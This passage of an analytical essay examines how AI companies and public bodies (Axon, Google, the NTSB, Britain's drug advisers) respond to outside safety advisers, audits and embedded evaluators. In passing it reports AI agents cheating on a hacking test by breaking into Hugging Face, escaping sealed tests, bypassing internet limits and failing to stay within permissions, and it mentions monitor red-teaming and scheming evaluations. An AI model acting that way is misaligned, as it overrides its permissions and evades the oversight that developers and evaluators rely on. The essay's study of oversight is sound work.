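OpenAI's hold on "Adult Mode" leaves open whether it will launch. The Financial Times also reported internal talk of scrapping the project entirely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica wrote that OpenAI was still studying the idea but had no launch date, and that the existing limits on erotic content still applied (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

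### Did the council make a difference?

OpenAI would probably have shelved the feature even if the council had approved of it. Its models had produced illegal scenes, its age-prediction system had let in millions of minors, and its investors saw little to gain. The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission into chatbots and children. In the week it shelved the feature, it also shut down its video app, Sora, as part of a retreat to its core products.

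If the models had worked and investors had been keen, OpenAI might have gone ahead even if the council had objected. The closest test of this came in January, when the company intended to proceed.

Both comparisons suggest other pressures decided the matter. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* likewise says that investors' criticism and internal resistance were reportedly decisive. But both this article and The Next Web's account rely on the Financial Times' anonymous sources, so neither independently confirms the other.

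OpenAI explained the hold by saying it wanted to research emotional attachment before deciding. Emotional attachment was one of the council's two main warnings, so this explanation is the best evidence that the advice had a delayed effect. But in documents that the Journal reviewed, OpenAI's own staff had also listed emotional overreliance as a risk, along with compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content. The staff and the council could have reached the same view separately, as could the FDA's reviewers and its committees.

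The advice may also have had an effect by leaking. The Journal's report appeared after the early March postponement and before the indefinite hold. An investor already worried about OpenAI's reputation could then read that the company's own advisers feared a "sexy suicide coach". The date of the investors' complaints would help to test this, because the leak can't have prompted complaints made before the report came out.

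On the available evidence, the council's advice failed in January, and its members got the outcome they wanted in March mostly for other reasons. The council probably added to the pressure on OpenAI, but nobody outside the company can say how much. What the Caesarean panel recommended may also have happened mostly for other reasons.

### Axon's vote on armed drones

Axon's ethics board had more time to study its question and could publish its views. The company set up the board in 2018 with specialists in AI, law, policing and civil liberties. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon publicly agreed not to do so at that time.

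The board then spent more than a year discussing a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers. The idea was that an officer might use the drone when he would otherwise fire a gun. In the spring of 2022 the members voted 8–4 against the trial.

On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to install in schools. The board responded publicly the same day. Its members had disagreed about the police trial, but all of them were concerned about how Axon had handled the school plan.

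Smith said in a statement on 5 June that he was pausing the project and regretted that some board members had chosen to withdraw. Nine members announced their resignation the next day.

The board's 8–4 vote against a limited police trial was not a consensus in the sense used here, and it concerned a different plan. But members who opposed that trial were unlikely to want the same weapon in classrooms. Smith could argue that a drone might stop the next gunman before the police arrived, so delay could also do harm. That is a reason to develop the drone quickly, but it doesn't explain why he had to announce it before the board had considered it.

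It is hard to tell how much the resignations contributed to the pause. Smith mentioned them in his statement, but he was also facing widespread public criticism of the idea of armed drones in schools, and he might have paused even if every member had stayed.

### Google's council, which never met

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google chose the members and planned to hold four meetings that year, then publish a summary of the discussions.

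Critics objected to the membership within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Some people also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

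Google had a reason to include a conservative on its council, because a council of only people its employees liked would miss views that many voters hold. But the employees had not agreed to that reasoning, and they would have had to carry out much of the council's advice. The case shows that a council can fail before its members agree on anything if the people it is supposed to influence don't accept who is on it. The council never gave any advice, so the case is not evidence of how Google treats advice.

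### How far three cases can be trusted

| | OpenAI | Axon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The company | The company | The company |
| What they could see | Company briefings; full extent unknown | The police trial in detail, the school plan only late | Nothing, as they never met |
| When the company asked about the disputed plan | After announcing it | Before the police trial, but not properly before the school announcement | Never |
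| Was the advice public? | Only through a leak | Yes | There was none |
| Outcome | Indefinite hold | Pause | Dissolved after nine days |

OpenAI and Axon both stopped only after their advisers' objections became public. This is weak evidence that advisers should go to the press, because the two cases are a biased sample, like the famous failures mentioned at the start. Outsiders know about these objections only because they became public.

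Selective press coverage can badly distort the picture of how companies respond to their councils. Suppose councils make 100 recommendations, and companies accept 80 and refuse 20. If the press reports 5% of the acceptances and half of the refusals, the public hears of four acceptances and ten refusals. Companies would then appear to refuse 71% of the advice they get, when they refuse only 20%.

OpenAI's advisers seem to have had some less visible influence. The company says their comments on parental controls helped it decide which controls to build first and shaped the tone of its messages to parents. It also says the council informed Trusted Contact, a feature that can alert someone close to a user in a serious safety situation. Both claims come from OpenAI itself and concern how to build protective features it had reason to want anyway. Persuading a company to give up a product its chief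 executive has promised is much harder.

One adviser, Johansen, has since joined OpenAI and by August 2026 was its head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to the company's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). She may now have more influence than the whole council did, much as the arms controllers gained influence when they took government posts. But the prospect of a job could make other advisers less willing to oppose the company. OpenAI's list of council members had shrunk to six by June 2026 and included neither Johansen nor Przybylski.

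Axon's decision on face recognition shows that a company will sometimes accept advice not to build something, though its acceptance may not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Most of the board that had advised against the technology had resigned more than three years earlier.

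## Safety researchers inside AI companies and the recommendations they share

Axon's advisers could resign and go back to their other jobs. Employees who work on ethics or safety at a technology company see far more of its products than an outside council does, but they depend on the company for their salary and can seldom stop a launch themselves.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on "responsible AI", a label that covers problems such as biased algorithms. The interviews took place in late 2019, mostly with people in the United States. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and 14 did it alone.

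They complained most often that organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or a regulator's attention. Some staff used this by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica [an investigative news organisation] found out about ...?" Several organisations set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for customers.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom focused on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and workshops. They heard of little open disagreement. Product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but the ethics staff's recommendations often had no effect because the staff had neither authority nor a budget.

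Launch dates were the main obstacle. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted the ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious objection would delay the launch. Interviewees who had joined a project at the design stage had better experiences, because they could still change its direction easily.

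Companies also judge teams by measures such as revenue or monthly users, and there was no agreed measure of fairness. James (a pseudonym), an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to show that the company would lose more money by letting its platform run freely than by adding friction. He never saw evidence strong enough to show this. He also had three bosses in three months. Technology companies reorganise often, and each time the ethics staff could lose colleagues they had spent time persuading.

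Dave, who had started his company's ethics programme, left because he expected to find a problem just before a launch and have to report it with nothing to protect him. Kate reduced the friction by avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offering to help teams make a better product. Her approach works when an unfair model is also a worse product, but is less useful when the right answer is to leave AI out of a feature. Several interviewees knew of such a case.

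Both samples are small, and both research teams found some participants through other interviewees. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The people who talked may have been unusually frustrated, or those with the worst stories may have stayed silent because they had the most to lose. Few managers took part in the study. One director who did said he had never needed the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

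Neither study measured how often companies ignore this kind of advice. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said that clients had failed to carry out some of their recommendations. Clients could still be following most of the advice they get. If an auditor makes ten recommendations and each has an 85% chance of being carried out, there is a $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%, chance that at least one won't be.

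The interviewees mostly dealt with fairness rather than the danger that an advanced model might help someone build a weapon or escape the control of the company that developed it. Researchers who study those dangers may have more influence, especially at Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI because they believed it wasn't taking safety seriously enough, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. One way to check is to trace a recommendation that these researchers have shared for years.

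### The 2023 survey

In a survey from spring 2023, almost every expert who replied wanted outsiders to audit AI models. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 51 who replied, about half worked at such companies.

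Of those who answered, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed with third-party audits of models. Agreement averaged 85.2% across all 50 listed practices.

Of the 92 experts asked, 51 replied. If all of them answered the question about audits, the 98% in favour were 50 people, who would still make up 54% of the 92 if everyone else had disagreed. Low turnout therefore can't explain the majority in favour, but the choice of experts might, since the researchers admit that they probably favoured people they already knew.

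Company employees gave the recommendations an average score of 1.54 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), compared with 1.36 for people at think tanks and nonprofits and 1.16 for academics. But their answers were anonymous and didn't commit their employers to anything.

The researchers suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. "Third-party audit" doesn't specify who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see, who reads the findings or what happens if they are bad. The phrase covers both an auditor who tests a finished model for a week and reports privately to the company, and one who works in the company's offices for a year and publishes everything. Companies and auditors argued about these differences for much of autumn 2026.

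### From testing models to checking arguments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including better testing of their systems. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) reported that the companies were doing more to probe their models for flaws and watermark AI-generated content, but described no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' replies, said it wasn't clear whether they would have taken the same measures without the commitments.

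Companies also promised to let government institutes test their models. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had let the UK's AI Safety Institute do so, but Haven's *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024) found it uncertain whether OpenAI had given the institute access before a release. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

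No binding American rule required any of this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the British evaluator Apollo Research, said in the Mint article that without hard constraints a company could easily persuade itself to cut testing short to keep up with rivals.

These agreements mostly concerned how models behave in tests. A fuller audit also examines the company's argument that the risk is acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for Anthropic in October 2025 when it reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models (METR, 2025).

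In May 2026 METR published a review of another Anthropic report, this one on the risks of AI that automates AI research. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and other problems.

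METR needs developers' cooperation, which gave it a reason to be gentle, but it published an unfavourable verdict anyway. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company could still respond to an unwelcome review by withdrawing that access.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the launch that January of AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and defined four levels of assurance, which begins to specify what the survey's wording had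 left open.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems.

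The promises that followed were more specific than the phrase in the survey. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. Its measures are voluntary, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they include work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

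Anthropic and OpenAI then had to negotiate terms with outside evaluators. Both at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

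The table compares three of these arrangements. The terms for Anthropic come from Reuters and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and those for OpenAI come mainly from the announcements thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
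| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, except about customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
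| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Two reports, with redactions; nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's job at OpenAI is much narrower than its job at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in one large run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi.

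Limiting which employees evaluators may talk to could greatly affect what they learn. Suppose five of a company's 100 safety staff know about a serious problem, and evaluators may talk to ten. If the ten are chosen at random, there is a 42% chance that at least one knows. If managers choose people they expect to be discreet, the chance could be close to zero, and the evaluators would have no way of telling. Evaluators who can talk to anyone can also follow up on one employee's hint by asking others.

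In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She complained that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors may ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

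Companies have some reason to limit outsiders' access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Anthropic faces the same risk but agreed to broader terms.

thezvi argues that OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge, and points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An audit of that kind would compare the company's policies with what its staff do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar objections to the terms, although the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over another matter.

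Anthropic says an evaluator should be economically independent of the company it examines, but the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's work. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

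OpenAI fired three safety employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the agreements allow. Dave worried about the same kind of risk when he left his job, and the quality of an audit may now depend on whether employees are willing to speak despite it.

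### Promises, a rule and some practice

Nobody can enforce the September pledges or the White House accord. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring audits, but only from 2028.

METR's dated list of its own work is more informative about what happens in practice than any pledge. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November 2026. A report on OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents appeared between the two reviews. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities.

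OpenAI's four new arrangements had hardly begun by December. Even if Apollo started on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until mid-March 2027.

Access can't make up for weak methods. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results reveal much about how a model will behave outside the test.

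An audit could also become another policy of the kind Bromley and Powell described, which staff carry out without achieving its aim. It helps only if a company changes something after a bad finding. METR's review of 5 November covered the same subject as the unfavourable one in May, so comparing the two would be a good way to see whether Anthropic's argument had improved.

### A dropped pledge and several pauses

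The experts in the 2023 survey also agreed that a company should pause development if it detects dangerous capabilities in a model. The average score was 1.6, compared with 1.8 for audits. Company employees agreed less strongly than the other respondents (1.4 against 1.9), but the sample was so small that the gap could be due to chance.

Anthropic once had a similar policy. In October 2024 it promised to delay releasing a model that came close to certain capabilities, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon, until it had contained the risk. In February 2026 it dropped a broader pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

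One argument for this condition is that a developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But if every developer reasons this way, only a clear leader will ever pause, and a leader may doubt that its lead is large enough. In terms of Granovetter's threshold model, Anthropic had offered to act first and then withdrew the offer.

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him saying the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks it needs. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields and to wait for new science before building much more capable systems.

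Ali and colleagues had heard the same complaint about launches several years earlier. Robinson's account suggests that the problem also affects people who work on the most advanced models. But he was criticising a culture more than any single decision, and his resignation doesn't show how often OpenAI rejected its safety staff's advice.

OpenAI did slow down several times that year. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access, the company paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

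Days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. In its reply to Robinson, OpenAI said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

Anthropic stopped some work too. It temporarily halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused some internal testing, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

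Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development in February, but by August it was pausing some of its work. Decoupling usually runs the other way, and an organisation keeps its policy but neglects the practice. The pauses weren't quite what Anthropic had pledged, because they applied to particular kinds of training and testing rather than to development in general.

The shelved release is the best evidence that safety work inside a company changed a major decision. Employees ran tests, the model did badly, and OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned for the following month. But a model that ignores its limits is also a poor product and a legal risk, so managers with no special interest in safety also had reasons to shelve it. OpenAI might have treated the same test results differently a year earlier, before its agents had attacked anyone.

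### How much the incidents explain

Judging by the dates alone, the incidents were the main reason for embedded evaluators. Experts agreed on audits in the spring of 2023. More than three years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and within about two months the heads of both companies had promised outsiders far more access than before. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would have recognised this pattern, and Haas expected leaders to seek expert help in a crisis.

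But outside reviews were already becoming more common. METR had been examining Anthropic's reports since October 2025, and four companies had joined its pilot by early 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described independent assessments as critical to AI safety eight months before the attack. The practice would probably have kept growing without the incidents, though more slowly and with narrower access.

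Years of agreement had also produced organisations that could do the work, so a company in a crisis had evaluators it could hire. On 28 July, about two weeks after the attack, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Donors may have promised much of that before anyone had heard of the incident.

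The incidents also don't explain why Anthropic gave evaluators more than OpenAI did, since OpenAI's incident was more notorious. A likelier explanation is that Anthropic had more practice working with evaluators. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one test of its monitoring systems, so the two organizations had already dealt with disputes over secrets and redactions. Anthropic may also have wanted to protect its reputation for caution, and two companies are too few to separate these explanations.

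Legal pressure is another possible cause. California sued OpenAI the week of its November announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 involving a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI itself linked the new assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. According to thezvi, the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

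Google and Meta will be a better test of whether the experts' agreement and the example of rivals influence companies, because they signed the accord without having had an incident as well known as OpenAI's. If they give evaluators similar access, both influences will look more important than they do now.

Incidents can also make a company less open. Anthropic's incidents began in cybersecurity evaluations, so it stopped outsiders from running such tests on its unreleased models. When it let the tests resume, it set new requirements for the organisations that run them.

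## Arrangements that oblige an institution to answer its advisers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, can't order changes, but the US Secretary of Transportation must respond to each of its recommendations by a set date, either accepting it or giving reasons for refusing it. An AI company, by contrast, can leave an evaluator's findings unanswered. Recipients carry out most of what the board recommends, so safety researchers who advise AI developers could learn from how it works.

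### From a crash to a closed recommendation

In September 2022 a seaplane dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail's control mechanism unscrew in flight. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, responded to three recommendations by telling mechanics to fit a new lock ring whenever they take the mechanism apart, warning operators about unapproved seals, and rewriting the assembly instructions. The NTSB closed all three recommendations in April 2026.

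Recommendations generally go through the same steps:

1. Investigators work out the probable cause. They have their own laboratories, so they don't have to rely on what a manufacturer or regulator tells them.
2. The board addresses each recommendation to the organisation best able to act on it, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or a union. It can do this before the investigation ends.
3. The recipient replies. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks for an answer within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the 90-day reply is compulsory for the Secretary of Transportation, who must adopt all, part or none of the recommendation and supply a timetable or reasons.
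4. The board classifies the reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and anyone can read both the recommendation and the reply in a free database.
5. Staff follow up until the board closes the recommendation, which usually takes several years. In 2025 they held 62 meetings with recipients and made 138 follow-up calls and emails.

### What the acceptance rate counts

According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out the recommended action for 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable (90%), including any where the recipient found an acceptable alternative, and 12 as unacceptable. The board's website lists lower counts for that year, 67 and 9, with no explanation for the difference, but the acceptable share is similar.

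These rates leave out open recommendations. If recipients carry out 60 recommendations in 100, refuse 13 and leave 27 open, the acceptance rate is 60 out of 73, or 82%, although recipients have acted on only 60%. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Transportation Department and the Coast Guard were open with replies that the board considered unacceptable.

The overall rate is also a poor measure of acceptance in recent years. In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the rate rises from 80.5% in 1988 to 82.2% in 2008 and never moves by more than 0.4 points in a year, so it is probably cumulative. Even if recipients had refused all 125 recommendations the board closed in 2025, the 82% would have fallen by less than one point.

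Some regulators do much worse than the average. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had nine recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 and six as unacceptable. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

### Recommendations that stall

In 2019 the board asked the FAA to define "aerial work" and "aerial photography" in its regulations, because operators could exploit the loose terms to take advantage of an exception. The FAA replied that its guidance to inspectors was enough and that a flexible definition was safer. About six years later it said it would do nothing more, and the board closed the recommendation, rating the FAA's response unacceptable. The FAA had explained its decision, as the law intends, but had not changed the regulation.

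A costlier proposal has also stalled. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In much of American airspace, aircraft must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. The board wants them to carry ADS-B In as well, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts and can warn the crew. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, said simulations showed that the airliner's crew could have had 59 seconds' warning and the helicopter's crew 48. The board had made this recommendation before, and she asked "how many more decades have to go by" before it had to repeat it after another tragedy. AVweb's *NTSB* reports that the FAA still hasn't indicated whether it will propose a rule.

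The FAA's replies to the NTSB's recommendations about the collision were public, so the board could show where it thought they fell short. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board rejected 11 of 33 replies. Only Congress could require the FAA to adopt the recommendations, and *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (WTOP, 2026) reports that the Senate and the House had each passed a different bill but left for the August recess without agreeing on one. Simpler measures moved faster, such as an agreement between the FAA and the Army to close a helicopter route near the airport.

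### How much the legal duty explains

The board's figures for 2025 allow a rough comparison between recipients. For the Transportation Department's agencies, which the duty covers, 27 of 33 closures (82%) were acceptable. For all other recipients, mostly organisations that the board can only ask to reply, 86 of 92 (93%) were.

The comparison suggests that much of the board's success doesn't depend on legal compulsion. Its investigators gather their own evidence, its recommendations are often as narrow as replacing a lock ring, and a manufacturer that ignores a published warning risks losing a lawsuit after the next crash. The comparison doesn't show that the duty does harm. The gap could be due to chance, and the board asks regulators for harder things, such as rules that cost a whole industry money.

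### Britain's drug advisers

Britain's Home Office must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) before changing drug law, as Drink and Drugs News' *Keep ketamine as class B, says ACMD* explains. It doesn't have to follow the advice. In 2008 the government decided to put cannabis in a stricter class against the council's recommendation, and in early 2009 it refused to move ecstasy to a less strict one.

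David Nutt, a professor at Imperial College London, chaired the council. In October 2009 he published a lecture criticising the cannabis decision and arguing that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying he could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against its policy. Several council members resigned in protest. Johnson had a point, since ministers may stop confiding in advisers who criticise them in public. But comparing the harms of drugs was part of Nutt's expertise, and advisers aren't much use if they can discuss only the findings that ministers welcome.

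In 2010 the government published principles committing it to respect its advisers' academic freedom. The Home Office's *Working Protocol between the Home Secretary and the Advisory Council* followed in November 2011. Under the protocol, ministers must not prejudge the advice, and must speak to the chair before finally rejecting it. If they reject a key recommendation, they send written reasons before commenting in public. They aim to respond within three months. In return, the chair raises concerns with ministers before speaking publicly, except on the council's formal work. The home secretary still chooses the members, and the protocol does not limit their dismissal.

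Ministers have continued to overrule the council. In 2023 it advised that the harms of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, did not justify control under the Misuse of Drugs Act. Chris Philp (2023), then the policing minister, replied that the government would control it anyway, citing a reported rise in harm and the drug's availability to young people. He added that he had full confidence in the council's scientific advice. The two positions may be consistent, because how much harm justifies a criminal offence is partly a political question. Possession for recreational use is now illegal, and repeat serious users face up to two years in prison.

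The council had also proposed restrictions on sales, such as limits on canister size. In a second letter, Philp (2023) accepted this proposal "in principle" and pointed out that the ban would be stricter. Anyone counting accepted recommendations would record this one as a success for the council, although the government had rejected its approach.

In January 2026 the council advised keeping ketamine in Class B and made 15 recommendations. Storey's *Ketamine to remain as Class B drug* reports that the government promised to respond "as a matter of priority". But 110 days later, Jones (2026), in *Ketamine*, told Parliament only that ministers would consider the recommendations carefully and respond. There was also a case for rejecting the advice. David Sidwick of the APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said the advice was not unanimous and that ketamine use among people aged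 16 to 24 had risen by 231% since 2013.

Accepting recommendations hasn't guaranteed action either. The government accepted all of the council's 2013 recommendations on ketamine, but ACMD's *Ketamine* finds it unclear to what extent they were carried out. The NTSB would have kept the recommendations open until it knew whether they had been carried out.

| | NTSB | Drugs council |
|---|---|---|
| Must the government ask for advice? | No, the board decides what to recommend | Yes, before changing drug law |
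| Deadline for a reply | 90 days, by law | Three months, which ministers can extend |
| What the reply must contain | A timetable, or reasons for refusing | Reasons for rejecting key recommendations |
| Who rates the reply | The board, in public | Nobody |
| Follow-up | Until the board closes the recommendation | No set procedure |

### Terms that advisers to developers could negotiate

Safety researchers who advise AI developers mostly have to negotiate their own terms, apart from the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The support for each option is labelled "measured" if it comes from counts or experiments, "historical" if it comes from particular cases, and "conjectural" if it rests on reasoning alone. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of any of these options at an AI developer.

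Researchers first have to decide whether to advise in private. A chief executive can follow private advice without appearing to lose an argument, and can share secrets with advisers who won't publish them. The evidence for private advice is historical. The officials who cut the nuclear target list in 1991 worked in secret and relied on trust. But a developer can also refuse private advice with few consequences, as OpenAI did when its well-being council objected to erotica. The later reversals at OpenAI and Axon are weak historical evidence for publishing advice.

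The company and its advisers could agree to keep advice private for 30 days and then publish it alongside the company's reply, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They should settle this before anyone knows what the advice will be, because a company that has just received an embarrassing recommendation has a reason to ask for silence.

Advisers who join before a plan exists can change it easily. For example, ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that joining at the design stage had gone better. But people who helped to design a safety test may be slow to see what is wrong with it. Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department in 1974 for a similar reason, though applying the argument to AI developers is conjecture. A company could avoid the problem by asking one group to help with the design and another to review the result.

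Advisers can also ask for particular rights:

| Request | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Advisers can find what a briefing leaves out, as the 1991 team did (historical) | Each person with access is another way for secrets to escape, and attackers have already stolen a key from METR (historical) |
| A named decision maker | Staff can't pass the advice around until everyone forgets it; the NTSB always names a recipient (historical) | The person may have the authority to refuse but not the budget to act (conjectural) |
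| A written reply by a set date | Advisers can tell a refusal from neglect, as with the FAA's reply on aerial work (historical) | A leader who has to answer early may refuse advice that later evidence would support (conjectural) |
| Power to delay a release | It works even if the chief executive disagrees (conjectural) | The company may choose advisers who seldom object, or tell them less (conjectural) |

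Access probably improves the quality of the advice most. Winquist and Larson's experiment on unshared facts also provides some support for it, though they didn't run the experiment in a company.

Advisers should ask for at least a written reply from a named person, which takes a company little effort. The reply should address each recommendation separately. Ministers sometimes do this. *Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD* does it for advice from the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs about a group of stimulant drugs. If a company won't agree to reply, advisers learn before they start work that it may not take their advice seriously.

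### Staying or resigning

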